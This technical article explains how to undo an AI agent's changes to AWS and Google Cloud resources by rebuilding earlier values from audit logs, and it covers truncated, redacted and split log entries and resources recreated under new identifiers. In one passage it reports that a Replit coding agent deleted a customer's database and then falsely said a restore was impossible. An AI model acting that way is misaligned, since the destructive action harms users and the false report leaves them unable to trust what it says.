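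Providers also change resources themselves. For example, AWS adjusts the number of EC2 machines in an Auto Scaling group to match the load. Suppose an engineer sets the group's desired size to 4 in March, AWS raises it to 20 by September, and an agent then sets it to 2. The last API call before the agent's set the size to 4, so an undo based on API calls would restore 4 machines instead of 20. CloudTrail records events that services generate themselves under a separate event type, `AwsServiceEvent`. A search should include these events where they exist.

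Google Cloud has a System Event log for changes that its own systems make. According to Google Cloud's *VMware Engine system audit logging information*, when a customer creates a private cloud in VMware Engine, the system updates the customer's resources and those updates appear in the log.

Google's logs may help reveal missing writes, because the authorization part of an entry can include the resource's `updateTime`, the time of its last update. If the agent's September entry gave an `updateTime` of 2 August and the last logged write dated from May, something had changed the rule in between. Google Cloud requires changes by users to refresh this time but says only that changes by the service "should" do so. The `updateTime` may also be missing, since these attributes are meant to help evaluate access conditions and a service may fill in little more than the resource's name and type.

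Masked values are easier to handle because the program can detect that something is missing. The last write to a database password may contain only asterisks, and a program that doesn't check for masking would send those asterisks as the password.

The other three failures produce values that look ordinary, so an undo plan should give the date and source of each value it would restore. An engineer who remembers a change in July can then object to a value from March.

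### Values the agent read before it wrote

An agent often inspects a resource just before changing it. For example, it may call `GetBucketPolicy` and receive the policy that an undo would need to restore. CloudTrail can log the call, including the bucket name and the time, but not the returned policy, because `responseElements` is null for read-only calls.

The agent's transcript, which is the record its software keeps of the model's messages, tool calls and their results, may still hold the value. If the software saved the full result of the read, the transcript contains the old policy.

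The log can help confirm that the saved policy was still in force when the agent overwrote it. CloudTrail entries can include a `requestID`, which the service generates, and AWS's Python library returns the same identifier with each response. If the transcript kept that identifier, a program can match the saved result to its log entry, then check whether anyone else changed the policy between the agent's read and its write.

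The program should use the tool's raw result, not the model's description of it, which may be wrong. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a customer's database and then told the customer that a restore was impossible. Replit's spokesperson later acknowledged to IT Brew that the agent was wrong (*How reversible is an agentic mistake?*). Even a raw result may be incomplete, since agent software often shortens long tool results before storing them.

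In the same article, Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends using fixed scripts for critical tasks. Such a script can write an "undo file" that contains the original state or the exact inverse operation. Saving the old value just before the write removes the need to search for it later. This protects only changes made through the script, so an agent that can also call the API directly needs the same safeguard for those calls.

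Google Cloud's log entries for read calls may contain more than AWS's if the customer has turned on Data Access logs. The entry format has a `response` field, though services can omit elements that are too large, privacy-sensitive or duplicated elsewhere in the entry. Google Cloud's *Change log for GCP_CLOUDAUDIT* gives indirect evidence that some services fill in this field for reads. It lists revisions to a parser, which converts audit entries into a common format for security analysis. In June 2024, Google added support for responses with a list of items, each with a versioning setting, a soft-delete policy and a setting that prevents public access. These look like the results of a call that lists storage buckets. If so, an agent that listed its buckets before changing one may have left the old settings in the log.

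### Google's fields for the original state

Google Cloud defines `resourceOriginalState` as "The resource's original state before mutation." The field is present only if the operation successfully modified the resource, so finding it also confirms that the call succeeded. If the field is missing, the call may have failed, or the service may not use it.

The definition makes an exception for changed fields that already appear elsewhere in the entry. It is unclear whether the exception covers a field when only its new value appears there, which matters for overwrites.

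The two readings differ for the agent's patch to `allow-admin`, whose request contains the new `sourceRanges`. If the exception applies only to old values that appear elsewhere, `resourceOriginalState` should contain 10.20.0.0/16. If it applies to any field in the request, the service could leave out `sourceRanges`, and the undo would have to rely on the search. Deletions don't have this problem because a request to delete a firewall rule contains none of its settings. Under either reading, the original settings belong in `resourceOriginalState` unless the response or metadata contains them.

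There is little public evidence that services fill in `resourceOriginalState`. The reference that defines the field doesn't list any service that uses it, and Google's sample entry from App Engine doesn't contain it. The parser's change log mentions many fields that describe changes but not this one, which is only weak evidence of disuse because the log begins in April 2023 and covers only revisions to the parser. A program should read the field when it is present, but a team that plans to depend on it should first change and delete a test resource and inspect the resulting entries.

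Google has stricter rules for recording a resource's location. A request that moves a resource must fill in both `originalLocations` and `currentLocations`, so the log entry shows where to move it back to. Requests that create or delete a resource fill in only `currentLocations`, which for a deletion at least shows where to create the replacement.

Some services record changes in their own formats. The parser's change log mentions `bindingDeltas`, which list changes to who has access to BigQuery datasets and tables, and `addedMetadataKeys` for virtual machines. A list of added keys is enough to remove them, but not to restore the previous value of a key that the agent overwrote. In March 2024, Google also added support for two request fields called `Original Data` and `New Data`. The names suggest that the request contains both states, but the change log does not identify the service that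 writes them.

A Google Workspace log entry can record both the old and new values. Sekoia's *Google Workspace*, a documentation page from a security company, reproduces a March 2024 administrator event that changed a strong authentication setting for an organizational unit called IT. The event's `OLD_VALUE` is `INHERIT_FROM_PARENT` and its `NEW_VALUE` is `true`. An undo should restore the inheritance. If it instead wrote back the "true" or "false" that was in effect before the change, the IT unit would no longer follow later changes to its parent's setting.

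### Inverting a policyDelta

For access policies, the most useful record is `policyDelta`, which some services put in `serviceData`. It lists the grants that a call added and removed. The following invented entry, with shortened account names, records an agent's change to a project:

```
methodName:     SetIamPolicy
resourceName:   projects/shop
policyDelta:    REMOVE  roles/storage.objectViewer   reports-job
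                ADD     roles/storage.admin          reports-job
                ADD     roles/viewer                 dana
response:       roles/storage.admin                  reports-job
                roles/viewer                         dana, omar
```

The agent replaced the reporting job's read access with full control of the project's storage, and it let Dana view the project. Omar could already view it. Treat a policy as a set of grants, each of which pairs a role with an account. Let P₀ be the policy before the call and P₁ the policy after it, with A the added grants and R the removed ones. Then

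```
P₁ = (P₀ − R) ∪ A
P₀ = (P₁ − A) ∪ R
```

The second line holds because a true difference lists a grant as added only if it was absent before, and as removed only if it was present. Removing the two added grants from the response and restoring the removed one gives the old policy, in which `reports-job` could read storage and Omar could view the project. Listing only real changes also avoids the false inverse that made `AttachRolePolicy` dangerous to undo. If Dana had already been a viewer, the delta would not have listed her, and the undo would not touch her access.

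The program should not send the reconstructed P₀ as it stands. `SetIamPolicy` replaces the list of grants, so if a colleague gave Priya access after the agent's call, sending P₀ would take it away. The program should read the live policy and apply the delta in reverse to that:

```
remove  roles/storage.admin          reports-job
remove  roles/viewer                 dana
add     roles/storage.objectViewer   reports-job
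```

The program then writes the result back with the etag it received when it read the policy. If somebody else changes the policy in the meantime, the etag no longer matches and Google Cloud rejects the write, so the program reads the new version and tries again. If a grant has a condition, such as an expiry date, the reversed change has to include it, or a temporary grant would come back as permanent.

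### A delta that disappeared in an export

Many companies export their audit logs to an analytics platform and keep them there for years, so a long backward search would probably run on the exported copy. *Mind the Gap*, a 2026 investigation by the security company Permiso, found that this copy can lack the delta.

Permiso removed audit logging for all services in a Google Cloud organization. This is also a `SetIamPolicy` call, because the policy contains audit settings as well as role grants. In Logs Explorer, Google's log viewer, the entry had a complete `policyDelta` with the action `REMOVE`, the service `allServices` and the types of logging switched off. In an analytics platform that received exported logs, the same event had a matching entry identifier, timestamp, method and caller, but the `policyDelta` was empty.

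A second event, from the same service and method as the first, removed a role from an account and kept its delta in the export. Google has marked `serviceData` as deprecated, but that doesn't explain why only one of the two entries kept its delta. The field isn't simply going out of use, either. Permiso noted that Cloud Storage was missing from Google's list of services that use it on 21 January 2026 but appeared in a later screenshot.

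Permiso attributes the loss to Google's export pipeline and says the choice of analytics platform makes no difference. The article doesn't name the platform, give the number of events tested, or describe a comparison between platforms. The matching identifiers are good evidence that one entry lost information on the way, but they don't show how often this happens or which other kinds of change are affected.

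Permiso was writing for teams that detect attacks, and its main concern was that detection rules relying on the delta would silently fail to fire. It also warned that enabling and disabling audit logging can look identical without the delta. In that case, an undo program couldn't tell from the entry whether to turn logging on or off. It should treat an empty `policyDelta` as missing information, not as proof that nothing changed. If Google Cloud still has the original entry, the program can fetch the delta from there.

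Otherwise, it has to search earlier `SetIamPolicy` calls for the previous audit settings. Many of those calls won't help, because by default `SetIamPolicy` updates only the role grants and leaves the audit settings alone. To change the audit settings, a caller has to name them in the request's update mask, a list of the fields to modify. The search must therefore skip every call whose mask omits them, or an ordinary role change would be mistaken for one that switched logging off.

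## Omitted, oversized and redacted payloads

A program can recover an old value from earlier log entries only if the log kept it. Providers leave out parts of requests and responses that are too long, secret, or the customer's own content, such as code. Length varies from call to call, so the program has to check each entry for signs of truncation. Secrecy depends on the parameter, so the program can use a list, prepared in advance, of parameters whose logged values may be unreliable. Customer content should never be in the log, so the program has to look for it wherever the customer stores it.

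Undoing a call often doesn't require the value missing from its log entry. If an agent changes a database password, undoing the change requires the old password, so masking does harm only in the earlier entry that set it. But undoing a creation depends on the identifiers in the call's response.

### Fields too long for CloudTrail

According to AWS, CloudTrail omits the `requestParameters` or `responseElements` field if that field exceeds 100 KB. Most configuration requests are far smaller. S3, for instance, limits bucket policies to 20 KB. Calls that act on many resources at once are more likely to exceed 100 KB, especially in the response.

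A customer described one such case on AWS's question-and-answer site, in *CloudTrail event too large*. The customer had set up a feed of events for `RunInstances`, the call that launches EC2 machines, and received this message instead of the complete event:

```
omitted:       true
originalSize:  109435
reason:        responseElements too large
```

The customer was puzzled because CloudTrail allows 256 KB for a whole event. The lower limit for a single field explains the omission.

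Losing the response to `RunInstances` is serious for an undo, because it contains the identifiers of the new machines, which `TerminateInstances` needs. The program may still be able to find the machines using the request, because AWS's tools usually add a `clientToken`, a random string that stops a repeated request from launching machines twice, and EC2 can list machines by that token. Before terminating anything, the program should check that the number of machines it found fits the number in the request.

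CloudTrail Lake, AWS's service for storing and querying events, allows more room. Customers can raise the maximum event size in one of its event data stores from 256 KB to 1 MB. CloudTrail then keeps a 300 KB response as long as the whole event stays within 1 MB. If the event is larger, CloudTrail cuts fields in this order:

```
annotation, requestID, additionalEventData, serviceEventDetails,
userAgent, errorCode, eventContext, responseElements,
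requestParameters, errorMessage
```

CloudTrail cuts the response before the request, so a very large event loses the identifiers of new resources before it loses the settings that the caller sent. `requestID`, which links an entry to the agent's transcript, and `errorCode`, which marks a failed call, come early in the order of cuts, but CloudTrail shortens them only if they exceed 1 KB, and they are normally much shorter. If the cuts can't bring the event under 1 MB, AWS says only that an error will occur.

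The larger limit helps only if somebody chose it before the agent made its calls, and many teams no longer can because AWS closed CloudTrail Lake to new customers on 31 May 2026. AWS recommends its monitoring service CloudWatch instead, according to *CloudTrail Lake availability change*. CloudWatch Logs has accepted entries of up to 1 MB since April 2025 (*Amazon CloudWatch Logs increases maximum log event size to 1 MB*, 2025), but AWS describes the relaxed limits on CloudTrail's fields only for event data stores. A new customer should therefore assume 100 KB until a test shows otherwise. Existing customers who move their history to CloudWatch should keep the old store, because the migration leaves out events from before 2023.

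### Putting a split Google entry back together

Cloud Logging, the Google service that stores audit logs, splits an oversized entry into smaller ones. According to Google Cloud's *Split audit log entries*, each part has a `split` object. `split.uid` is the same for every part of one original entry, `split.index` gives the part's position, starting from 0, and `split.totalSplits` gives the number of parts.

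To rebuild a split entry, a program collects the parts with the same `uid` and checks that their number matches `totalSplits`. It sorts them by `index`, starts with a copy of part 0, and adds the pieces of `request`, `response` and `metadata` from each later part. Cloud Logging divides only those three subfields of the payload and repeats the others, such as the method name and status, in every part, so the program must count all the parts as one call.

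Text, lists and nested objects can continue from one part to the next, according to the Japanese edition of the same page, Google Cloud's *監査ログエントリの分割*. A number or a true-or-false value appears whole in a single part. Lists need the most care, because a cut can fall inside an element. This invented list of address ranges spans two parts:

```
index 0    ["10.20.0.0/16", "192.0.0.0/2"]
index 1    ["", "4", "198.51.100.0/24"]

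joined     ["10.20.0.0/16", "192.0.0.0/24", "198.51.100.0/24"]
```

The empty string at the start of the second list keeps the positions aligned. The program has to join elements that share a position, because placing one list after the other would produce five elements instead of three.

A program that read only part 0 could restore a firewall rule that admits far too many addresses. The full range, 192.0.0.0/24, covers 256 addresses. The fragment 192.0.0.0/2 is also a valid range, but it covers a quarter of all IPv4 addresses, or about a billion.

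Some content may still be missing after reassembly. Google Cloud suggests the filter `split.index = 0` for queries that should return only the first part of each split entry. If a company used that filter for its log exports, the exported copy would lack every later part, though `totalSplits` would show that parts were missing. Google's audit format also has no general marker for parameters that a service left out because they were too large, unlike CloudTrail, which has the `omitted` object.

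In Google's worked example, the first part has a different `uid` from the other three. This contradicts the rule and is probably a typo, so developers who test their code on the example should expect the test to fail.

### Secrets that the log leaves out

AWS's *Redact sensitive data from CloudTrail logs* describes three ways for developers to keep secrets out of log entries. They can strip a field in their own code or mark it as sensitive so that CloudTrail redacts it. CloudTrail can also redact fields whose names contain words such as "password", but AWS advises developers to use this only as an extra layer. Depending on the service, an entry may show masking text in place of the secret or omit the parameter entirely.

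Masking text at least shows that the caller set the value. In AWS's sample log entry for creating a database in RDS, its managed database service, `masterUserPassword` appears as four asterisks in both the request and the response. Elastic's attack-detection rule *AWS RDS DB Instance or Cluster Password Modified* relies on this by searching successful changes for the field name followed by an asterisk.

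A parameter that is missing from the log is harder to handle. Lambda is AWS's service for running code without managing a server, and its functions often read database addresses and keys from named settings called environment variables. AWS omits the `Environment` parameter from log entries for `CreateFunction` and `UpdateFunctionConfiguration`. If an agent changes a function's timeout, the entry may therefore look the same whether or not the agent also replaced all the function's variables.

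This omission can make the backward search produce the wrong value. If the logged creation call has no `Environment`, the search assumes the function started with the default, which is no variables. Restoring that default would delete every variable the function needs. A program should fall back on a default only for parameters that the provider logs.

Redaction can also remove values that aren't secret. In *Show sensitive data in cloudwatch cloudtrail logs*, a customer wanted to know when someone had changed a virtual machine's termination protection, a setting that blocks the machine's deletion. The log entry for `ModifyInstanceAttribute` contained `<sensitiveDataRemoved>` instead of the value. The machine's current setting doesn't show whether the call changed it.

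EC2 user data is text that a caller supplies when launching a machine, often a script that installs software on the first start. *Explore the Power and Pain of User-Data*, an exercise from the security research firm Securosis, has readers launch a machine with a made-up username and password in this field. AWS removes the text from the `RunInstances` log entry. Anyone with read permission for EC2 can still see it in the machine's settings until somebody terminates the machine.

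The evidence is weaker for Parameter Store, the part of AWS Systems Manager that holds configuration values. Trend Micro's *SSM Parameter Encryption* recommends encrypted parameters for values that should not appear as clear text in CloudTrail logs, which suggests that CloudTrail may log unencrypted values. A team can check this by writing a harmless value of each type and reading the resulting log entries.

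New keys are easier to undo. A sample log entry from AWS for `CreateKeyPair` masks the private key but shows the key pair's identifier, which is enough to delete the pair. Programs sign AWS requests with access keys. AWS returns the secret half of an access key only at creation, and nobody can recover it later, according to AWS's *AccessKey*. Deleting a new access key doesn't require the secret half, but if the agent deleted an old key, somebody has to issue a replacement.

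Google Cloud's Compute Engine stores startup scripts, SSH keys and other settings as metadata, which are key-value pairs attached to a machine or project. A log entry may list the added metadata keys in `addedMetadataKeys`, but it is unclear whether Compute Engine also logs their values. Changing a harmless metadata key on a test machine and another on a test project would show what each log entry contains.

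| Call | Missing value | Effect on the inverse |
|---|---|---|
| RDS `CreateDBInstance` | Master password | None, because deletion needs only the database's name |
| RDS `ModifyDBInstance` | New master password | The entry shows a password change, but earlier entries mask the old password too |
| Lambda `CreateFunction` | Environment variables and uploaded code | None for deletion; the entry can't supply them for a later undo |
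| Lambda `UpdateFunctionConfiguration` | Environment variables | Unknown whether the call changed them |
| EC2 `RunInstances` | User data | None for termination; a replacement machine would lack its script |
| EC2 `ModifyInstanceAttribute` | Termination protection, in one reported case | Unknown which setting the agent sent |
| EC2 `CreateKeyPair` | Private key | None |
| IAM `CreateAccessKey` | Secret half of the key, which AWS never shows again | None |
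| Systems Manager `PutParameter` | Possibly the new value | The old value may be available by version number |
| Secrets Manager `PutSecretValue` | The secret | A program can reactivate the earlier version without reading it |
| Compute Engine metadata changes | Possibly the values | A program can remove added keys; changed and deleted keys need another source |

### Code and files

Google Cloud's *Package google.cloud.audit* states a rule against logging customer content: "It should never include user-generated data, such as file contents." The rule can't cover everything a customer writes, because Google's own sample entry contains an access policy, which customers write. It seems to allow configuration and exclude content, though some items could count as either. A startup script, for example, is a program that Compute Engine stores as a setting.

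AWS omits `ZipFile`, the archive of uploaded code, from the log entries for Lambda's `CreateFunction`, `UpdateFunctionCode` and `PublishLayerVersion` calls. The last of these uploads code that several functions share. S3's data events also leave out file contents. Raising a size limit would not add any of this content to the log.

### Replaying the masking text

An undo tool can turn a missing value into a new fault. In the following invented case, an engineer sets a database password in March and an agent changes it in September. The company copies its CloudTrail entries into an analytics system, which replaces every password field with `[REDACTED]`. The undo tool searches that copy:

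```
12 March       ModifyDBInstance   dBInstanceIdentifier shop,
                                  masterUserPassword [REDACTED]
21 September   ModifyDBInstance   dBInstanceIdentifier shop,
   (agent)                        masterUserPassword [REDACTED]

wrong inverse: ModifyDBInstance(DBInstanceIdentifier = shop,
                                MasterUserPassword = "[REDACTED]")
```

RDS requires at least eight characters for a MySQL password, and `[REDACTED]` has ten, so the call succeeds. The shop's application still can't log in, and the database now has a password that anyone familiar with the logs might guess. CloudTrail records the undo as an ordinary password change with the value masked, so the log doesn't show what went wrong.

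If the tool had read CloudTrail's own entry, RDS would have rejected the four asterisks as too short. That protection is accidental. A Systems Manager parameter can hold four asterisks, and `<sensitiveDataRemoved>` is long enough for an RDS password. A tool should therefore test every value before it builds a call:

```
for each value v that the plan would restore for parameter x:
    a part of the split entry is missing         -> unknown
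    the field contains an "omitted" marker       -> unknown
    x is on the list of redacted parameters      -> unknown
    v matches a known masking text               -> unknown
    otherwise                                    -> use v
```

The list of redacted parameters is more reliable than the list of masking texts, because the texts vary and a company's own systems can add more. Besides asterisks and `<sensitiveDataRemoved>`, CloudTrail entries can contain `HIDDEN_DUE_TO_SECURITY_REASONS`, which AWS writes in place of the username when a console sign-in fails because the username was wrong. A developer can start the parameter list from AWS's machine-readable API descriptions, which mark some fields as sensitive, but those marks may not be enough because CloudTrail can also redact a field based on its name. The list should also include parameters that the provider omits entirely, such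 as Lambda's `Environment`, so that the search does not treat their absence as a default.

When a value is unknown, the tool should leave the parameter out of the inverse call if the operation allows it. `ModifyDBInstance` keeps the current value of any setting that the caller doesn't send, so the tool can restore the database's backup schedule without touching its password. The undo plan should list the password as unresolved. The RDS API never returns passwords, as ManageEngine's *AWS RDS DB Instance or Cluster Password Modified* points out, so somebody has to supply the old password from elsewhere or set a new one and update the applications that use it.

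### Following a version number to the missing value

Some log entries omit the value but identify a stored copy of it, as with Secrets Manager, AWS's store for passwords and keys. Each write creates a new version of the secret that nobody can alter afterwards. The label `AWSCURRENT` marks the version in use. AWS's tools add a random `clientRequestToken` to each write, and Secrets Manager uses it as the new version's identifier, according to AWS's *put_secret_value*.

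In July 2021, Frankster asked on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, whether uploading a secret through AWS's tools would expose it in the logs. A user called Maurice tested this and posted two CloudTrail entries. The first was for `CreateSecret`, which created a secret called `/demo`, and the second was for a `PutSecretValue` call 23 seconds later. Neither contained the secret, but each contained its token. That is enough to undo the second call:

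```
UpdateSecretVersionStage
    SecretId:             /demo
    VersionStage:         AWSCURRENT
    MoveToVersionId:      5c59462b-d05c-4cfa-a224-a8d60f3edeff
    RemoveFromVersionId:  61297703-b519-4e9e-8984-aacd40db826b
```

The call makes the first version current again, and the undo program never has to read or store the secret. Secrets Manager also puts the label `AWSPREVIOUS` on the version that was current before the latest one. The program can't rely on that label in place of the identifier, because if the agent had written to the secret twice, `AWSPREVIOUS` would mark the agent's first value.

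The old version must also still exist. Secrets Manager keeps the 100 most recent versions and everything created in the last 24 hours. It logs its removal of older versions as `SecretVersionDeletion`, according to AWS. The inverse call changes only the stored secret, so if the agent also changed the password in the database, the two will no longer match.

Parameter Store numbers each version of a parameter. In an example from AWS's *Use PutParameter with an Amazon SDK or CLI*, a call overwrites a parameter and the response gives the new version number, 2. If the log entry includes that response, the program can look up version 1 in the parameter's history and write the old value back as version 3.

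The program can restore a Lambda function in a similar way if somebody has published a version of it. Publishing saves the code and the settings, including the environment variables, under a version number, and CloudTrail logs the `PublishVersion` call. Suppose a team published version 7 after its last deployment and an agent then changed both the code and the variables. The program can read version 7 and copy its code and variables back, but first it has to check that nobody else updated the function between the publication and the agent's first change. The search for those updates has to include variants of the event names, because CloudTrail can log `UpdateFunctionCode` as `UpdateFunctionCode20150331v2`.

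AWS omits only directly uploaded archives from the log, so if a caller loaded the code from S3, the logged request includes the bucket and object names. This reference is reliable if it includes the object's version. Otherwise, someone may have replaced the file since. If the agent deleted the whole function, its published versions were deleted too.

If an EC2 machine was launched from a launch template, a stored set of launch settings with numbered versions, the program can look for the user data there. If the `RunInstances` request specifies version 3, the program can read the startup script from that version. If it specifies `$Latest`, the program must determine which version was latest when the machine launched. The script may still be wrong, because a caller can override the template with user data in the request, which the log would not show.

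## Recreated resources with new identifiers, addresses and keys

If an undo program recovers every setting of a deleted resource, it can send the original creation call again. The result has the same configuration but is a different resource, because the provider chooses a new identifier, and sometimes a new address or key, for each creation:

```
March, logged:         CreateSecurityGroup(name web, vpcId vpc-0ab1)
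                       -> groupId sg-0aaa
September, replayed:   CreateSecurityGroup(name web, vpcId vpc-0ab1)
                       -> groupId sg-0bbb
```

`CreateSecurityGroup` has no parameter for the identifier, so the caller can't request `sg-0aaa` again. Any script or launch template that contains `sg-0aaa` now refers to a group that doesn't exist. The replayed call is therefore a compensating call, and the program still has to repair those references.

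### Who chooses an identifier, and who can take it

The caller chooses some identifiers and the provider assigns others. Once an owner gives up an identifier of either kind, another customer may be able to take it.

| Identifier | Who chooses it | Can another customer take it? | Result of recreation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS role name | Caller | No | Same name |
| AWS role ID | AWS | No | New ID |
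| Google service account email | Caller chooses the first part | No | Same email |
| Google service account numeric ID | Google Cloud | No | New ID |
| Security group or machine ID | AWS | No | New ID |
| Elastic IP address | Usually AWS | Yes | Old address, if it is still free |
| S3 bucket name in the global namespace | Caller | Yes | Same name, if it is still free |
| Route 53 name servers | AWS | Possibly, by setting up a zone on the old servers | Usually four different servers |

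A role or service account has a chosen name and an assigned ID. Recreating it restores the name people see but not the ID, which the provider may use to decide who has access.

### An AWS role recreated under the same name

Every AWS role has a trust policy, which lists who may take on the role. The policy refers to another role by its Amazon Resource Name (ARN), a full name that includes the account number and the role's own name. Suppose the trust policy of a role called `report-reader` admits the role `billing-job`. An agent deletes `billing-job`, and an undo program recreates it:

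```
1  Somebody saves the trust policy of report-reader
       text sent:      arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/billing-job
       AWS stores:     AROAOLDEXAMPLE

2  The agent deletes billing-job
       AWS displays:   AROAOLDEXAMPLE

3  The undo recreates billing-job, with the ID AROANEWEXAMPLE
       AWS stores:     AROAOLDEXAMPLE     (no match)

4  The undo saves the trust policy again with the ARN
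       AWS stores:     AROANEWEXAMPLE     (match)
```

When somebody saves a trust policy that names a role's ARN, AWS converts the ARN into the role's unique ID, and converts it back for display. After the role is deleted, the policy shows the raw ID because there is no ARN to convert it to. The recreated role has the old ARN but a new ID, so the trust policy doesn't match it. Replacing the old ID with the ARN and saving the policy again makes it apply to the new role.

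The log entry that set the trust policy should contain the ARN, because the caller sent it. The program can resend the policy document from that entry unchanged, provided that `billing-job` exists again and nobody has edited the trust policy since. This repair is easy to overlook because the agent never called any operation on `report-reader`. A program that only inverted the agent's calls would recreate `billing-job`, find that its name, ARN and permissions matched the log, and stop after step 3.

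AWS stores the ID for security reasons. AWS re:Post's *Understanding AWS's handling of deleted IAM roles in policies* explains that if policies relied on the name, anyone who could delete and recreate a role might gain the access that other policies had granted to the original. An undo sends the same creation call as such an attacker would, so AWS cannot tell them apart.

The same conversion affects policies on other resources. CloudNation's *AWS IAM roles and policy references* describes a queue whose policy allowed one role to send messages. A deployment deleted and recreated the role without changing the queue's policy, and users of the new role could no longer send messages. An identifier starting with `AROA` had replaced the role's ARN in the policy.

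Recreating a role can also give it too much access. Suppose a bucket policy denied `billing-job` access to payroll files by naming the role as the principal, the identity a statement covers. AWS would have stored the denial against the old role's ID, so it would not cover the recreated role. If the role's own permissions allowed it to read every bucket in the account, it could then read the payroll files.

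Policies that check the name in a condition are an exception. AWS doesn't convert ARNs in the condition key `aws:PrincipalArn`, so a grant written that way applies again as soon as somebody recreates the role. This makes an undo easier, but it also removes the protection against an attacker who recreates the role.

To find broken policies, a program can search for the old role's ID, which is in the logged response to the original `CreateRole` call. If the log doesn't go back that far, the program can look for any principal that starts with `AROA`, or with `AIDA` for a user. Such a string means that AWS can't match the principal to an existing role or user. The prefix doesn't show which role was deleted, so a person may have to sort out a policy that contains two such strings.

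### A Google service account recreated under the same email

A service account is a Google Cloud identity for programs. Access policies refer to it by its email address, according to Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview*. Suppose `reports-job` can read the storage in a project, and an agent deletes the account. With shortened addresses and numbers, the grant changes as follows:

```
before the deletion     serviceAccount:reports-job@...
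                            roles/storage.objectViewer

after the deletion      deleted:serviceAccount:reports-job@...?uid=1234
                            roles/storage.objectViewer

after the recreation    deleted:serviceAccount:reports-job@...?uid=1234
                            roles/storage.objectViewer
                        (the new account has uid 9876 and no role)
```

Google Cloud does not apply the old grant to the new account. Its *Understanding allow policies* gives the same reason as AWS, that a new identity should not inherit the roles of a deleted one. The rule covers every type of deleted principal, including users and groups.

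The program can repair the policy by adding `serviceAccount:reports-job@...` with the same role. Google Cloud always applies this addition to the new account, even if the deleted one is still listed. The program can then remove the `deleted:` line, which no longer serves any purpose.

This repair is easier than the AWS one because the deleted account's email remains visible in the policy, next to the role it held. A program can search the policies of projects, folders, buckets and other resources for `uid=1234` to list the lost grants. Google Cloud automatically removes these entries within 60 days of the deletion. After that, the program needs an older record of the policy. Google Cloud's *Restore a previous version of an IAM allow policy* suggests using the last successful `setIamPolicy` call before the change or the history in Cloud Asset Inventory.

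A program should check a logged policy before copying grants from it. A policy logged before the deletion contains the plain email, which now refers to the new account. If the policy was logged afterwards, it may contain the `deleted:` form, which the program should first convert to the plain email because Google Cloud's *Principal identifiers* says not to add deleted principals to policies.

### Machine addresses

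Restoring a machine can change its address even if nobody deleted it. Nikki's two stopped machines can be started again, but a stopped machine loses its ordinary public IP address, which AWS says cannot be recovered. The machine gets a different public address when it starts, so a colleague who connects to the old one will no longer reach it. Its identifier and private address stay the same.

If the agent terminated the machine, its replacement gets a new identifier, and AWS normally picks a new private address from the subnet. But `RunInstances` accepts a specific private address, and the log entry for the original launch should contain the old address in its response. The program can request that address again if no other machine is using it, so applications that connect by private address don't need to change.

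An Elastic IP is a public address that AWS allocates to an account rather than to a machine, so it stays the same when the machine stops. Releasing one puts it back into a pool, and the customer may be able to reclaim it from there. The log entry for the release doesn't contain the address, however. The sample request in AWS's reference contains only an allocation ID, and the parameter for the address itself is deprecated. The program has to search backward for the call that allocated the address:

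```
4 March        AllocateAddress    response: publicIp 203.0.113.3,

allocationId eipalloc-0aa7
21 September   ReleaseAddress     request:  allocationId eipalloc-0aa7
   (agent)

undo:          AllocateAddress(Domain = vpc, Address = 203.0.113.3)
```

AWS's *AllocateAddress* states that recovering a released Elastic IP address fails once another account holds it. Recovery also fails if it would take the customer over the limit on Elastic IPs, according to AWS's *Release an Elastic IP address*. The agent could cause this second failure by releasing one address and allocating another, in which case the program should release the new address first. Even if recovery succeeds, the old tags are lost. AWS requires callers to detach an Elastic IP from any resource before releasing it, so the program also has to reattach the recovered address to its machine.

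The program needs to act quickly because other systems may still be using the released address. AWS's *ReleaseAddress* tells customers to update their DNS records and any servers or devices that communicate with the address. If `shop.example.com` still points to 203.0.113.3 when another customer receives that address, the shop's visitors will connect to that customer's machine. Prowler's *Check if Route53 Records contains dangling IPs*, a rule in a security scanner, rates this risk as high severity. If the program can't reclaim the address, it should change the DNS record immediately.

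### Hostnames and name servers

AWS builds a load balancer's public hostname from the name the caller chose and a string that AWS generates. The hostname of an API hosted on AWS's API Gateway starts with an identifier that AWS assigns. A recreated load balancer or API therefore has a different hostname. If users reach the service through the company's own domain, the program can usually repair this by changing one DNS record. But if a mobile app contains the AWS hostname, installed copies will fail until their users update them.

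Google Cloud Run, which hosts programs that respond to web requests, gives each service a hostname made up of its name, project number and region. Recreating a service under the same name in the same project and region restores that hostname.

Recreating a DNS zone causes more trouble. A hosted zone in Route 53 holds a domain's records. By default, AWS gives each new zone its own set of four name servers, which answer queries about the domain. The registrar, the company that registered the domain, publishes the names of those servers so that the rest of the internet can find the records.

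Most of the contents of a deleted zone are easy to recover. According to AWS's *DeleteHostedZone*, callers can delete a zone only if it contains nothing but its default records. An agent must therefore delete the other records first, and each Route 53 `DELETE` request includes the full record. An undo can create a new zone and add these records to it, using the new zone's identifier.

The domain still won't work, because its registration lists the old name servers. OutsideCentre (2019) asked about this problem on AWS's forum in *Incorrect NS record returned for domain after re-creating hosted zone*. According to the accepted answer, Route 53 ignores the name servers in a domain's registration when it creates a zone. Somebody has to copy the new server names into the registration, and the change can take up to 48 hours. If the zone served a subdomain, such as `eu.example.com`, the new names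 go in the parent zone instead.

Until then, someone could hijack the domain and route its traffic to their own resources, which AWS warns can happen after a zone is deleted. *Protection from dangling delegation records in Route 53* discusses domains whose registration points to name servers the owner has lost. To guard against the remaining risks, AWS advises customers to make sure that the parent's records match the zone's current name servers. The undo plan should therefore treat the change at the registrar as urgent.

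Customers can avoid the change with a reusable delegation set, a group of four name servers that several zones in one account can share. AWS's *CreateReusableDelegationSet* can make one from the servers of an existing zone. If a team did this before the agent deleted the zone, the program can assign the same four servers to the replacement, and the registration stays correct. If the team made the set after creating the zone, the original creation request won't include it, so the program should list the account's delegation sets before replaying that request.

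### Bucket names that another customer can take

For most of S3's history, all customers have shared one set of bucket names. When somebody deletes a bucket, another account could claim its name. An application that still writes to that name may then send its files to that account's bucket, if the bucket's policy accepts them.

In March 2026, AWS introduced a reserved set of S3 bucket names for each account and region. Customers who use it are assured that the names they want will always be available to them, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 introduces account regional namespaces for general purpose buckets* (2026). The names combine a prefix with account details in a fixed pattern, and the feature was available in 37 regions at launch, as heise online's *AWS S3* reported. The feature is optional and applies only to new buckets. AWS still states that other accounts can re-create names deleted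 from the global namespace.

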